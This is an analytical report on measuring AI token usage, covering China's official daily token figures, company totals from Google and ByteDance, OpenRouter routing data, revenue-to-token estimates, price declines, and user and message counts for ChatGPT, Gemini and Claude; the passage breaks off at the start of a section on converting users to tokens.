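ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported in December 2025 that its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. That is more than 1.5 quadrillion a month, which exceeds Google's company-wide total from two months earlier. Google's total is a fairer comparison than either API rate because Doubao runs in ByteDance's own apps and also serves outside customers.

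These figures are all about a year old or older. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026, so growth since then could easily outweigh the differences in definition. Adding different companies' figures together can also count the same tokens twice, because a coding assistant that sends its requests to Google may publish its own token count.

### China's national figure

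China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, publishes the country's average daily token count. Its head, Liu Liehong, announced the most widely quoted figure, 140 trillion, on 24 March 2026. Zhu's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* describes this as the average for March up to then. The agency's earlier figures were 100 billion for the start of 2024 and 100 trillion for the end of 2025.

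English versions of the statistic vary. An interview republished by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) refers to "token calls", a literal translation of the Chinese term, but a call normally means a request, which can involve thousands of tokens. Fortune (2026) describes the same 140 trillion as tokens that China processes, which is the natural reading. For a population of 1.4 billion, that is 100,000 tokens per person per day, roughly the length of a novel. Most of this must be text that software reads and writes without anyone looking at it.

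In its announcements, the agency gives the number without explaining how it was calculated. It does not say there whether companies report their own counts, whether the total includes input and cached tokens or use by Chinese companies' customers abroad, or how it treats models that businesses run on their own machines. In November 2026 Liu said that the agency would next improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, according to National Business Daily (每经网, *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景*, 2026). If the agency adds up company reports, the companies are therefore probably counting tokens in different ways.

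ByteDance's 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025 can be used as a rough check on the national figure of 100 trillion. It would be half the total, which is plausible for the market leader, though ByteDance may include use outside China. Xiaomi's MiMo model had passed 1 trillion a day by April 2026, less than 1 per cent of the March national figure.

The official figures do not fit together easily. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) takes both an annual total and a set of daily rates from a national survey of data resources. Use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and came to 21.1 quadrillion for the year. That total implies an average of 58 trillion a day. Steady exponential growth from 1 to 100 trillion would give a much lower average:

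(100 − 1) ÷ ln(100) ≈ 21.5 trillion a day, or about 7.8 quadrillion for the year

Even linear growth would give only 18.4 quadrillion tokens for the year. A total of 21.1 quadrillion would mean either that use rose fastest early in the year and slowed later, which is the opposite of the "exponential growth" that officials described (Fujian provincial government, 2026), or that the total includes something the daily rates leave out. Estimates of China's use in 2025 are therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

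A newer number has weaker support. In August 2026, 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a short item in the newspaper Securities Times, cited a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that China had passed 500 trillion tokens a day by June. It gave no agency or method for the number. In September, 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), in the People's Daily, repeated the number but attributed it only to "data", so it adds no evidence. If the number is comparable with March's, use grew by 53 per cent a month that spring, after growing by 12 per cent a month over the winter. The spread of agents and a wider definition could each explain some of that acceleration.

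### What can enlarge a count

AI answers that a company adds to an existing product can raise its token count without anyone deciding to use AI. Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, in May 2024. A year later they had 1.5 billion monthly users, and over the same year the company's token total rose fiftyfold. Google has not published how many of those tokens came from AI Overviews, but the share could be large. If each user saw one summary a day, and each summary took 3,000 tokens, mostly from web pages that the model read, AI Overviews would have used 135 trillion tokens a month, or 28 per cent of the May 2025 total.

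The Gemini app, by contrast, probably accounted for a modest share. Pichai said in October 2025 that queries in the app had tripled since the second quarter. Google's total rose by 320 trillion tokens between the July and October announcements. If tokens per query stayed the same, tripling added twice the app's earlier volume, so that earlier volume was at most 160 trillion, about a sixth of July's 980 trillion. The periods do not match exactly and tokens per query may have fallen, but the app's user numbers are still a poor guide to Google's token total.

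A model's token count rises when it does more intermediate reasoning on the same questions. A 500-token answer that follows 4,500 reasoning tokens adds 5,000 tokens to the total, ten times as many as the answer alone. Early in 2026, Pichai told investors in the *Q4 earnings call* that since its launch, Gemini 3 Pro had processed three times as many tokens a day as its predecessor, 2.5 Pro. He presented this as a sign of fast adoption. It could also mean that the new model reasons at greater length or that people give it longer documents, and the token count alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

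Cached tokens can have an even larger effect, especially with agents. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 tokens of code and then takes 40 steps, writing 500 tokens at each. The software sends the code and all the earlier steps back to the model every time. The model has handled only 70,000 different tokens, but a count that includes every rereading reaches 2.4 million. Two companies doing identical work could therefore publish totals that differ by a factor of 34. Securities Times attributes the surge in Chinese demand partly to agents that search, reread their context and call tools over many rounds, the kind of use where this difference is greatest.

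A company that includes images in its token total chooses how many tokens each image counts as. By May 2026 people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. If Google counts each as about 1,300 tokens, they add up to 65 trillion tokens, or 2 per cent of a single month's total. Video and audio need similar rules, so adding a video feature can change a company's token total in a way that has little to do with growth in text.

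### Totals mistaken for rates, and missing dates

Writers can easily attach a token count to the wrong time period. The venture investor Tunguz described Google's API traffic at the end of 2025 as an "annualized run rate of over 430 trillion". The traffic was ten billion tokens a minute, which is 432 trillion a month, or about 5.3 quadrillion a year. Tunguz also calculated growth of 52 times by dividing 430 trillion by 8.3 trillion a month, which treats 430 trillion as a monthly figure. A reader who took "annualized" literally would underestimate Google's API traffic by a factor of twelve.

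Pichai said that nearly 350 Google customers each processed more than 100 billion tokens in December alone, a threshold equivalent to 1.2 trillion a year. Microsoft expected over 250 customers to each process more than a trillion in a year, so Google's threshold was slightly higher and more customers had passed it. Tunguz also compared these figures, but without adjusting for the different periods, and inferred from Microsoft's tenfold higher threshold that its largest customers used far more.

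Readers could make a similar mistake with Google's later statements. In July 2026 Pichai said that more than 2,000 enterprises had each used over 100 billion tokens, but over 12 months rather than one. An enterprise could therefore qualify with a twelfth of the average monthly usage needed for December's count of 350, so comparing the two counts does not show that the number of large customers grew nearly sixfold.

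Customer milestones also give very little information about volume. In April 2026 Google had 330 cloud customers that had each processed at least a trillion tokens in a year, and 35 of them had reached 10 trillion. Together they must have processed at least 645 trillion:

295 × 1 trillion + 35 × 10 trillion = 645 trillion

By then, Google's API was handling more than that in a single month. The milestones set only a minimum, so the true volume from these customers could be many times higher.

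China's total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025 averages about 1.8 quadrillion a month, a third more than Google's 1.3 quadrillion in October of that year. Comparing China's annual total directly with Google's monthly one would wrongly suggest that China's usage was 16 times as high.

A missing date can distort a growth rate just as badly. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a news flash published by the business outlet Yicai on 17 November 2026, called 500 trillion tokens a day the "latest data" without giving a month, although Securities Times had already reported that number for June. Ten days earlier, 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026), an infographic from People's Daily Online, still used March's figure of 140 trillion. A reader who dated the 500 trillion to November would calculate growth of 17 per cent a month since March, whereas the June date implies 53 per cent.

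### Whether token totals measure use

Pichai calls tokens a good proxy for the scale of AI adoption and describes many of them as "representing a problem being solved". Liu treats token use as a key indicator of how much value the AI industry creates. The Decoder objected in October 2025 that Google's total mainly reflects computing effort and is weak evidence of how much people use AI or what they gain from it.

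Critics are right that token counts don't measure value. An agent that fails a task after 40 steps adds more tokens than one that succeeds after ten. Rereading, hidden reasoning and automatic search summaries can also raise the total without any change in people's behaviour. But growth in use probably explains much of the recent increase. In the year to May 2026, daily requests in the Gemini app rose more than sevenfold, while Google's token total rose 6.7-fold. These figures give no sign that tokens grew faster than requests, though they aren't proof, because the app is only one of many products.

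The total is also a poor measure of computing effort. Google cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 per cent during 2025 by changing the models and using its chips better. If a unit means a token, Google could serve four and a half times as many tokens for the same money at the end of the year, so token growth over that year would greatly overstate the growth in Google's spending on serving. However, Pichai did not define the unit, and if he meant a request, the saving per token could be larger or smaller.

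The API series is better evidence of demand. Businesses pay for most of those tokens, so Google cannot raise the number just by adding a summary to a page that people already visit. The series grew from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in a year, which means that customers chose to send far more work to Google's models, even if agents' rereading makes up part of it. The company total is more useful for checking hardware estimates. In May 2026 Google's systems were handling about 107 trillion tokens a day, so any estimate of its chips and their efficiency has to imply enough capacity to process that volume, whatever the mix of new, cached and reasoning tokens.

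## Using API routers and prices

Companies publish token totals that mix new, cached and generated tokens, and they rarely break those totals down by model. An API router has the model and the count of each token type for every request it handles. But its customers are an unusual group, so its records are better evidence of what requests look like than of how many there are worldwide. An estimator who knows a developer's API revenue can also estimate its token volume by dividing that revenue by the average price per token.

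### What a router records

A developer with one OpenRouter account can use models from many companies by naming a model in each request. According to *OpenRouter Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a directory page on Tools.us.org, customers pay each provider's list price, and OpenRouter charges a fee when they buy credit (5.5 per cent on the standard plan).

OpenRouter logs the time of each request, the model, the provider, the number of input and output tokens, the response time and whether the model called a tool. Reasoning tokens count as output. OpenRouter determines the region of each request from the billing address, so all of an international company's requests may be counted in the region of the office that pays.

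OpenRouter's public *LLM Rankings* cover less than the log does because they leave out requests that customers keep private. They also list the free and paid versions of a model separately. They rank models by tokens, so a model that writes at length can rank above one that does the same work in fewer tokens.

### The study of 100 trillion tokens

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *State of AI* in December 2025. The study used records of billions of requests over about two years and focused on the 13 months to the end of November 2025. The researchers never saw the text of the requests or answers.

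The study used labels that OpenRouter had already produced to find out what people used the models for. OpenRouter ran about 0.25 per cent of prompts and answers through a Google text classifier, using only data from customers who had agreed to share it in return for lower prices. The classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned topics to it. The researchers then grouped these topics into categories such as programming, role-play and translation. An average prompt by then had about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 characters, so the classifier processed only about 4 per cent of it. Companies with confidential material were probably also less likely to accept the discount, which would tilt the sample towards hobbyists.

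| Measure | Earlier figure | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens going through reasoning models | Negligible (early 2025) | Over 50% |
| Average input per request | About 1,500 tokens (early 2024) | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average output per request | About 150 tokens (early 2024) | About 400 tokens |
| Programming's share of tokens | About 11% (early 2025) | Over 50% |
| Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens | As low as 1.2% (late 2024) | Nearly 30% in some weeks |
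| All open-weight models' share of tokens | – | About a third |
| Role-play's share of open-weight tokens | – | About 52% |

The figure for reasoning models counts all of their input and output tokens, so it doesn't measure how many reasoning tokens they produce. For example, a request with 6,000 input tokens adds all 6,000 to the figure, even if the model generates only 200 reasoning tokens.

Programming caused most of the growth in prompt length. Coding requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories hardly grew. OpenRouter found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so programming's share of tokens is much larger than its share of requests. If it accounted for half of all tokens, it accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent of requests. The 11 per cent starting figure is less reliable than the later one because consistent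 task labels only became available in May 2025.

Role-play includes interactive fiction, character chat and adult content. The researchers suggest that people choose open-weight models for it because they often have fewer content restrictions. If role-play made up 52 per cent of open-weight tokens, and open-weight models handled a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, then role-play on open-weight models alone made up about 17 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens.

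The researchers call their data a "representative cross-section" of how people use models, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the study covers one platform for a limited time and misses enterprise use, models that people run on their own machines, and companies' internal systems. They also used indirect signs, such as tool calls to identify agents. They warn in particular against concluding that small models are in decline, since people often run those models themselves.

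### OpenRouter's traffic in 2026

When the study came out, OpenRouter was handling just over 1 trillion tokens a day, roughly an eighth of the 8.6 trillion going through OpenAI's API. OpenRouter's traffic has since grown about thirtyfold.

| Period | Published figure (trillion tokens) | Per week (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | More than 1 a day | More than 7 |
| Early January 2026 | 6.4 a week | 6.4 |
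| Week to 23 August 2026 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Early September 2026 | 137 a week | 137 |
| October 2026 | 790 a month | 178 |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | 210 | 210 |

The January and August figures come from 未来科技界 (2026), *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首*, a Chinese column that follows OpenRouter's weekly data. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) gives the September figure, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives the November one. At 210 trillion tokens a week, OpenRouter would process nearly 11 quadrillion in a year. Its total for 2026 will be far lower because traffic was much smaller at the start of the year.

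OpenRouter's rankings support the September figure. The ten most used models processed 75.6 trillion tokens in the week to 6 September, or 55 per cent of 137 trillion, a plausible share for a service with hundreds of models. The company's home page is less useful because in early September it still advertised "300T+" tokens a month, about half of what the weekly figure implies.

Agents account for most of the growth. According to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), the accounts that OpenRouter classifies as agents produced 76 per cent of October's tokens, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Other use also grew, reaching 190 trillion tokens in October, about six times OpenRouter's entire traffic in January.

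Nagle and Yue's estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of all inference is probably out of date. If OpenRouter's 790 trillion tokens a month were 1 per cent of the total, the world would be processing 79 quadrillion a month. China's reported rate for June and the higher estimate of Google's current total add up to only about 21 quadrillion.

### Who is missing from the data

Routers attract developers who compare models and switch between them. A company that has settled on one supplier has little reason to pay a router's fee, and a large company can often get a discount by signing a contract with the supplier. Router data also excludes people who use the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps.

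Most tokens on OpenRouter go to cheap models, even though Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the service's users as mainly developers and others eager to use frontier models. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, collected about six weeks of data and found that roughly 80 per cent of tokens went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3 per cent to models that cost $5 or more. If all tokens were billed at input prices, with the expensive models charging $5 and the cheap ones 20 cents, the two groups would bring in about the same revenue.

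Token counts and spending can therefore point to different leaders. No Anthropic or Google model was among the ten most used by tokens in the week to 6 September. Yet EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter users spent more on Anthropic's models than on Google's all year until 30 November. Neither ranking measures the companies' shares of the whole market, since most of their customers buy elsewhere.

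Free offers distort the data further. In August an anonymous developer released a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter. Within three days it had processed 11.6 trillion tokens, most of that week's 18.1 trillion increase in traffic. In the September ranking, free versions of two models accounted for 8.7 trillion of the top ten's 75.6 trillion tokens. xAI gave away one of its coding models for a time in 2025, so *State of AI* excluded the company from its chart of programming providers.

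Free use does not explain the growth over the whole year, however. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use grew 44-fold between the weeks beginning 5 January and 16 November. Total token use, including free tokens, grew about 33-fold over the same period.

OpenRouter's growth is a poor measure of growth in the rest of the market. Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, while OpenRouter's grew nearly 25-fold in the nine months from January. Multiplying OpenRouter's volume by a fixed factor to estimate world demand would have overstated the growth several times over. OpenRouter's shares by task, country and developer are similarly poor estimates of shares in the whole market.

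Data about individual requests are more widely useful. A coding agent resends its files and earlier steps whether its requests go through a router or straight to the developer, so its ratio of input to output should be similar in both cases. The share of cached tokens is less certain to be similar, because a router that moves a conversation to another provider loses the calculations stored with the first. Agents that buy directly might therefore have an even higher cached share. OpenRouter's counts also give reliable minimums. If a model processed 12 trillion tokens there in a week, it processed at least that many in total.

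### From revenue to tokens

Developers disclose revenue more often than token counts, and their prices are public. The calculation is:

tokens = API revenue ÷ average price per token

The average has to reflect the mix of token types. If c, i and o are the shares of cached input, new input and output, then:

average price = c × cached price + i × input price + o × output price

OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), a newsletter from October, supplies both prices and a mix. For each million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. In September, agents' tokens on OpenRouter were about 87 per cent cached input, 12 per cent new input and 1 per cent output:

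0.87 × $0.20 + 0.12 × $2 + 0.01 × $10 ≈ $0.51 per million tokens

Without caching, the same tokens would cost $2.08 per million. Neither figure includes the extra fee some providers charge to store the calculations.

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month from its API and sells everything at Sonnet 5's prices. The table shows how many tokens that revenue implies under four mixes. The first row uses a common rule of thumb, three input tokens for every output token with no caching. For chat, OpenRouter reports that output makes up about 12 per cent of tokens and new input more than half, assumed here to be 60 per cent. For agents in January, OpenRouter reports a cached share of about 60 per cent, and output is assumed to be 2 per cent. The last row uses the September mix.

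| Mix (cached / new input / output) | Average price per million | All tokens (trillion) | New input and output (trillion) | Output (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (0 / 75 / 25) | $4.00 | 250 | 250 | 63 |
| Chat (28 / 60 / 12) | $2.46 | 407 | 293 | 49 |
| Agents, January (60 / 38 / 2) | $1.08 | 926 | 370 | 19 |
| Agents, September (87 / 12 / 1) | $0.51 | 1,946 | 253 | 19 |

The total number of tokens varies almost eightfold, while the number of new input and output tokens stays between 250 and 370 trillion. Because cached tokens can greatly increase the total while adding little revenue, revenue is a much better guide to the number of new tokens than to the total a company might announce. Without knowing the mix of token types, an estimator could say only that the total was between 100 trillion, if all were output, and 5 quadrillion, if all were cached.

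Most developers sell several models, which makes the average price harder to calculate. According to Tunguz, OpenAI has charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna since 30 July. Suppose each model brought in $500 million and, for simplicity, every token cost the input price. Sol's revenue would pay for 100 trillion tokens and Luna's for 2,500 trillion, or 2,600 trillion in all. An estimator who divided $1 billion by the midpoint of the two prices, $2.60, would get 385 trillion and miss 85 per cent of the tokens. It is safer to divide each model's revenue by its own price and add the results. When only total revenue is public, the estimator has to guess the split, and the answer depends most on the share of revenue from cheap models.

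The calculation also works in reverse. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts OpenRouter's revenue at an annual rate of $140 million in July 2026. If all of it came from the 5.5 per cent fee, customers were spending about $210 million a month. Over 300 trillion tokens, that averages about 70 cents per million. This average is rough because the spending and the token count may not describe the same month, and the count includes free use. It is still only about a third of Sonnet 5's price for new input, which suggests that an estimate based on one well-known model's list price could be far off.

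### When a price limits the cost of serving

If a provider covers its costs, the price of a job is an upper limit on the cost of serving it. The limit applies to the whole bill, not necessarily to each kind of token, because a provider can lose money on output and make it back on cached input.

Open-weight models give the most informative limits. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026), an analysis of daily price lists, notes that several hosts can offer such a model at different prices, while a closed model has a single seller. Competition pushes the hosts' prices towards cost, and a host that did not develop the model has no research spending to recover, so the lowest price from an established host is a fair estimate of the serving cost. But a host with idle chips may temporarily sell below full cost, since it pays for the chips whether or not anyone uses them.

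For a closed frontier model, the limit can be far above the true cost. A million agent tokens that sell for 51 cents cost 41 cents to serve if the developer's gross margin is 20 per cent, but 15 cents if it is 70 per cent. Company accounts sometimes disclose the margin, which can't be worked out from the price alone.

The price of a free or subsidised model puts no limit on the cost of running it. Ox Alpha was free, but the chips that processed its 11.6 trillion tokens still cost money. Developers may accept such losses to win customers, test a model before its official release or collect data.

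Discounts don't change the limit, but they make the token estimate too low. If large customers pay 30 per cent less than the list price, dividing the revenue from them by the list price undercounts their tokens by 30 per cent.

Subscription revenue has to come out of the total before the total is divided by a price per token, because subscribers pay the same however much they use. Someone on a $200 monthly plan who runs agents through a billion tokens on Sonnet 5 would owe about $510 at API prices, but dividing the $200 by the API price would give only 390 million tokens. For a light user who pays $20 and uses 2 million chat tokens, the same calculation overestimates usage at about 8 million.

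### How fast prices fall

The average price OpenRouter's paying customers paid per token fell by 83 per cent between early January and mid-November 2026, as spending rose 7.6-fold and token use 44-fold. In the last four weeks of that period, token use rose by 39 per cent but spending did not grow, which implies that the average price fell by 28 per cent. Fortune reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023.

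A panel of businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp also shows a steep fall in the price per token. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that the panel's token use grew 11.1-fold and its spending 4.7-fold, and puts the fall in price at 43 per cent. But those growth figures imply a fall of 58 per cent, to 42 per cent of the earlier price.

List prices changed much less. overfeed.news recorded the prices of 421 paid models on OpenRouter every day from 22 August to 19 November, and 76 per cent never changed. Of the 732 changes it counted, 97 per cent were to open-weight models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counts 129 price cuts and 123 price rises in November, when the average price paid was still falling fast.

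Much of the fall in the average must therefore come from changes in what customers buy. Caching and the growth of agents could produce a large part of it without any price cut. If every request went to Sonnet 5 at constant prices, with the mixes in the table above, and agents' share of tokens rose from half in January to seven eighths in September, the average price would fall from $1.77 to $0.76 per million tokens, or by 57 per cent. For the total fall to reach 83 per cent, cheaper models and price cuts would have to lower the remaining price by another 60 per cent. Asplund reports that Chinese open-weight models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half, which would lower the average much as a price cut would.

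How quickly the price of a task falls depends on whether an older or smaller model can do it. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) distinguishes the price of a fixed level of ability, which falls steeply each year, from the cost of running the newest models. SnipVote's AI-written summary of the essay, also titled *Jevons Paradox in AI* (2026), says that the price of fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, while running frontier models at maximum effort becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive. The exact ranges deserve little weight, but list prices diverge in the same way. Tunguz reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5. Six days later, OpenAI's new price for Luna was $1.20.

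An increase in tokens per task can widen the gap. If a hard problem took 10,000 output tokens at $25 per million on last year's best model and takes 40,000 at $50 on this year's, the cost of solving it has risen from 25 cents to $2. Meanwhile, a customer who only needs a document translated can move to a cheaper model and pay a small fraction of the old price.

Customers paid very different rates for different tasks in 2025. The median category in the OpenRouter study cost 73 cents per million tokens after caching. Technology questions cost far more than any other category, and finance, health and academic work were also above the median, while translation and role-play were below it. An average price from a coding service would therefore be a poor one to apply to a company that sells mainly to banks. The study's prices are from a single time, so they don't show which tasks were getting cheaper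 fastest.

Forecasters sometimes use price falls to predict demand, but the figures they rely on are easy to misuse. OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity, which compares growth in token use with the fall in price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. A value of 1 means that cheaper tokens leave total spending unchanged. Kedrosky describes elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero", but spending growth, not elasticity, had reached zero. In 2025, the OpenRouter study found that a model that was 10 per cent cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. That figure compares different models, while the newer one follows the whole platform over time. The newer measure also treats all growth in use as the result of falling prices, including growth that came from better agents or new customers. A forecaster could not use either figure to predict what would happen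 if one developer cut its prices.

A revenue-based estimate should use prices and a token mix from the same months as the revenue. At the average rate of decline on OpenRouter in 2026, the price paid per token falls by about 40 per cent in three months. Dividing October's revenue by July's average price would therefore undercount the tokens by about 40 per cent.

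## Counting users, messages and kinds of use

Because subscriptions have a flat price, revenue is a poor guide to how many tokens ChatGPT or the Gemini app processes. For these products, estimators usually multiply the number of users by messages per user and tokens per message. Companies often announce how many users they have. A study using OpenAI's records gives a figure for messages, but there is very little public evidence on tokens per message.

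### What each count includes

A weekly active user is usually an account that someone used at least once in seven days, even for a single question, and a monthly active user is the same over a month. Anyone who counts for a week also counts for the month around it, so a product's monthly figure is always at least as high as its weekly one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone* quotes OpenAI's definition of a business customer, which is any organisation that pays for its workplace version of ChatGPT or for its API, so a two-person firm and a bank with 50,000 staff each count once.

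News outlets reported more than once in 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion users, because they used different measures. In June, American Bazaar's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly users becoming fastest app to hit milestone* (2026) reported monthly users of ChatGPT. On 31 July OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users", which Abdullahi (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* without giving a time period. News Central's *OpenAI Exceeds One Billion Active Users* says that number covered all the company's products. By the end of September ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). OpenAI's own DevDay summary, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), refers only to 1.2 billion users in total.

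| Company | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | Over 35 million | Weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its agent products |
| OpenAI | Over 100 million | Paying subscribers, consumer and business |
| OpenAI | 2.5 million | Businesses |
| Google | Over 1 billion | Monthly users of the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | 11,900 | Customers spending over $100,000 |

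OpenAI reported more than 50 million paying subscribers in February and more than 100 million in December, but the February figure left out business plans, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives February's business users as a further 9 million. The comparable February figure is therefore about 59 million, and the paying base grew by about 70 per cent rather than doubling.

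Google's figure covers the Gemini app and leaves out people who only see AI answers in Search. Rijo notes that Alphabet's latest results contain no figures for the app's daily users, paying subscribers or revenue. Anthropic's IPO filing describes customers by how much they spend. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the filing's count of large customers and average spending of under $75 a month for Claude Enterprise users who do not write code. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users across its apps. Meta builds the assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, so that total could include many people who tried it once from a search bar.

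User counts for different assistants can't be added together, because many people use several. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 30 per cent of US internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. These shares sum to about 57 per cent, but if every Gemini and Claude user also used ChatGPT, only 30 per cent of internet users would use any of the three.

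The same forecaster's numbers can be used to convert roughly between monthly and weekly users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports them without the word "weekly", as 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Gemini. If those are monthly figures, about four fifths of monthly users are active in any given week, and Gemini's billion monthly users would be about 800 million weekly users. Claude's share is 5.4 per cent in both reports, so that number is probably assigned to the wrong period in one of them.

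### What people send to ChatGPT

The main source on messages is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, including Aaron Chatterji of Duke and David Deming of Harvard. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Silicon Canals, software sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and no human read them. The sample came from consumer plans, so it excludes business accounts and the API. It also excludes users who said they were under 18 or had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages.

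Daily messages rose from about 451 million in June 2024 to more than 2.6 billion a year later, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news article on the paper. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University, puts weekly users in mid-2025 at more than 700 million. Together these give the average number of messages per user:

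2.6 billion × 7 days ÷ 700 million ≈ 26 messages a week

Over the same year, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to over 70 per cent. Work messages still grew, from about 210 million a day to somewhat under 780 million if the shares apply to all messages. About one message in ten involved tutoring, a share that might have been higher if the sample had included under-18s.

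The average of 26 is well over a year old and could have risen or fallen since. The paper found that growth in use was levelling off among people who had held accounts the longest. OpenAI said in July 2026 that people use its models more deeply as they gain confidence. Both can be true if use climbs for some months after someone joins and then flattens. If so, a rush of new users would temporarily lower the average.

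### What people ask Claude to make

Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index, a study of what people do with Claude. The newest, *Economic Index June 2026 report* (Anthropic, 2026), uses conversations sampled every day. The previous edition, published in March (Anthropic, 2026), covered a single week in February. Claude classifies the conversations by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation is for work, study or personal use, as Anthropic (2026) described in January's edition.

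The June edition covers Anthropic's own apps, its coding agent Claude Code, and API requests sent directly to Anthropic, but not those sent through another company's cloud service. In the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent.

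Anthropic also compared how many tokens different kinds of work take. Among work conversations in the chat app and Cowork, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many. Building an app therefore took at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. A typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. Tokens from small and large models count equally in these comparisons.

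The report expresses token use relative to the median and gives no total. Even an exact median would be a poor guide to the total, because a few very long conversations can use most of the tokens. If 99 conversations use 2,000 tokens each and one uses 2.4 million, the median is 2,000 but the average is about 26,000. Multiplying the median by the number of conversations would here miss more than nine tenths of the tokens.

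Message counts have a similar weakness. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Counting messages would make the Claude Code session look like a thirteenth as much work.

### What surveys and panels add

Outside surveys mostly count people, while company logs count messages or sessions, so their results can look contradictory. MediaPost reports that more than 60 per cent of US AI users say they use it for work, yet over 70 per cent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Both can be true, because someone who sends three work messages and seven personal ones each week counts as a work user in a survey, even though most of their messages are personal.

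Rijo reports that Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70 to 50 per cent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 per cent. Comparing these shares with Emarketer's figures for weekly users suggests that ChatGPT users send about 20 per cent more prompts each than Gemini users. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so this difference may not be real.

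The ranking also depends on who is counted. Emarketer puts Claude far behind its rivals among internet users, but Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's data cover only businesses that use its services.

Anthropic ran its own survey and linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their Claude sessions, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions. Women made up 12 per cent of respondents. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which account for 4 per cent of US employment. Managers were 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks were 4 per cent of sessions, so an analyst who guessed people's jobs from their logged requests would miss most of the managers.

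Counting uses in logs can also give a wrong idea of which ones matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions, which found that data analysis was the largest research use, at 33.7 per cent. Scientists in a survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

### From users to tokens

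The calculation itself is short:

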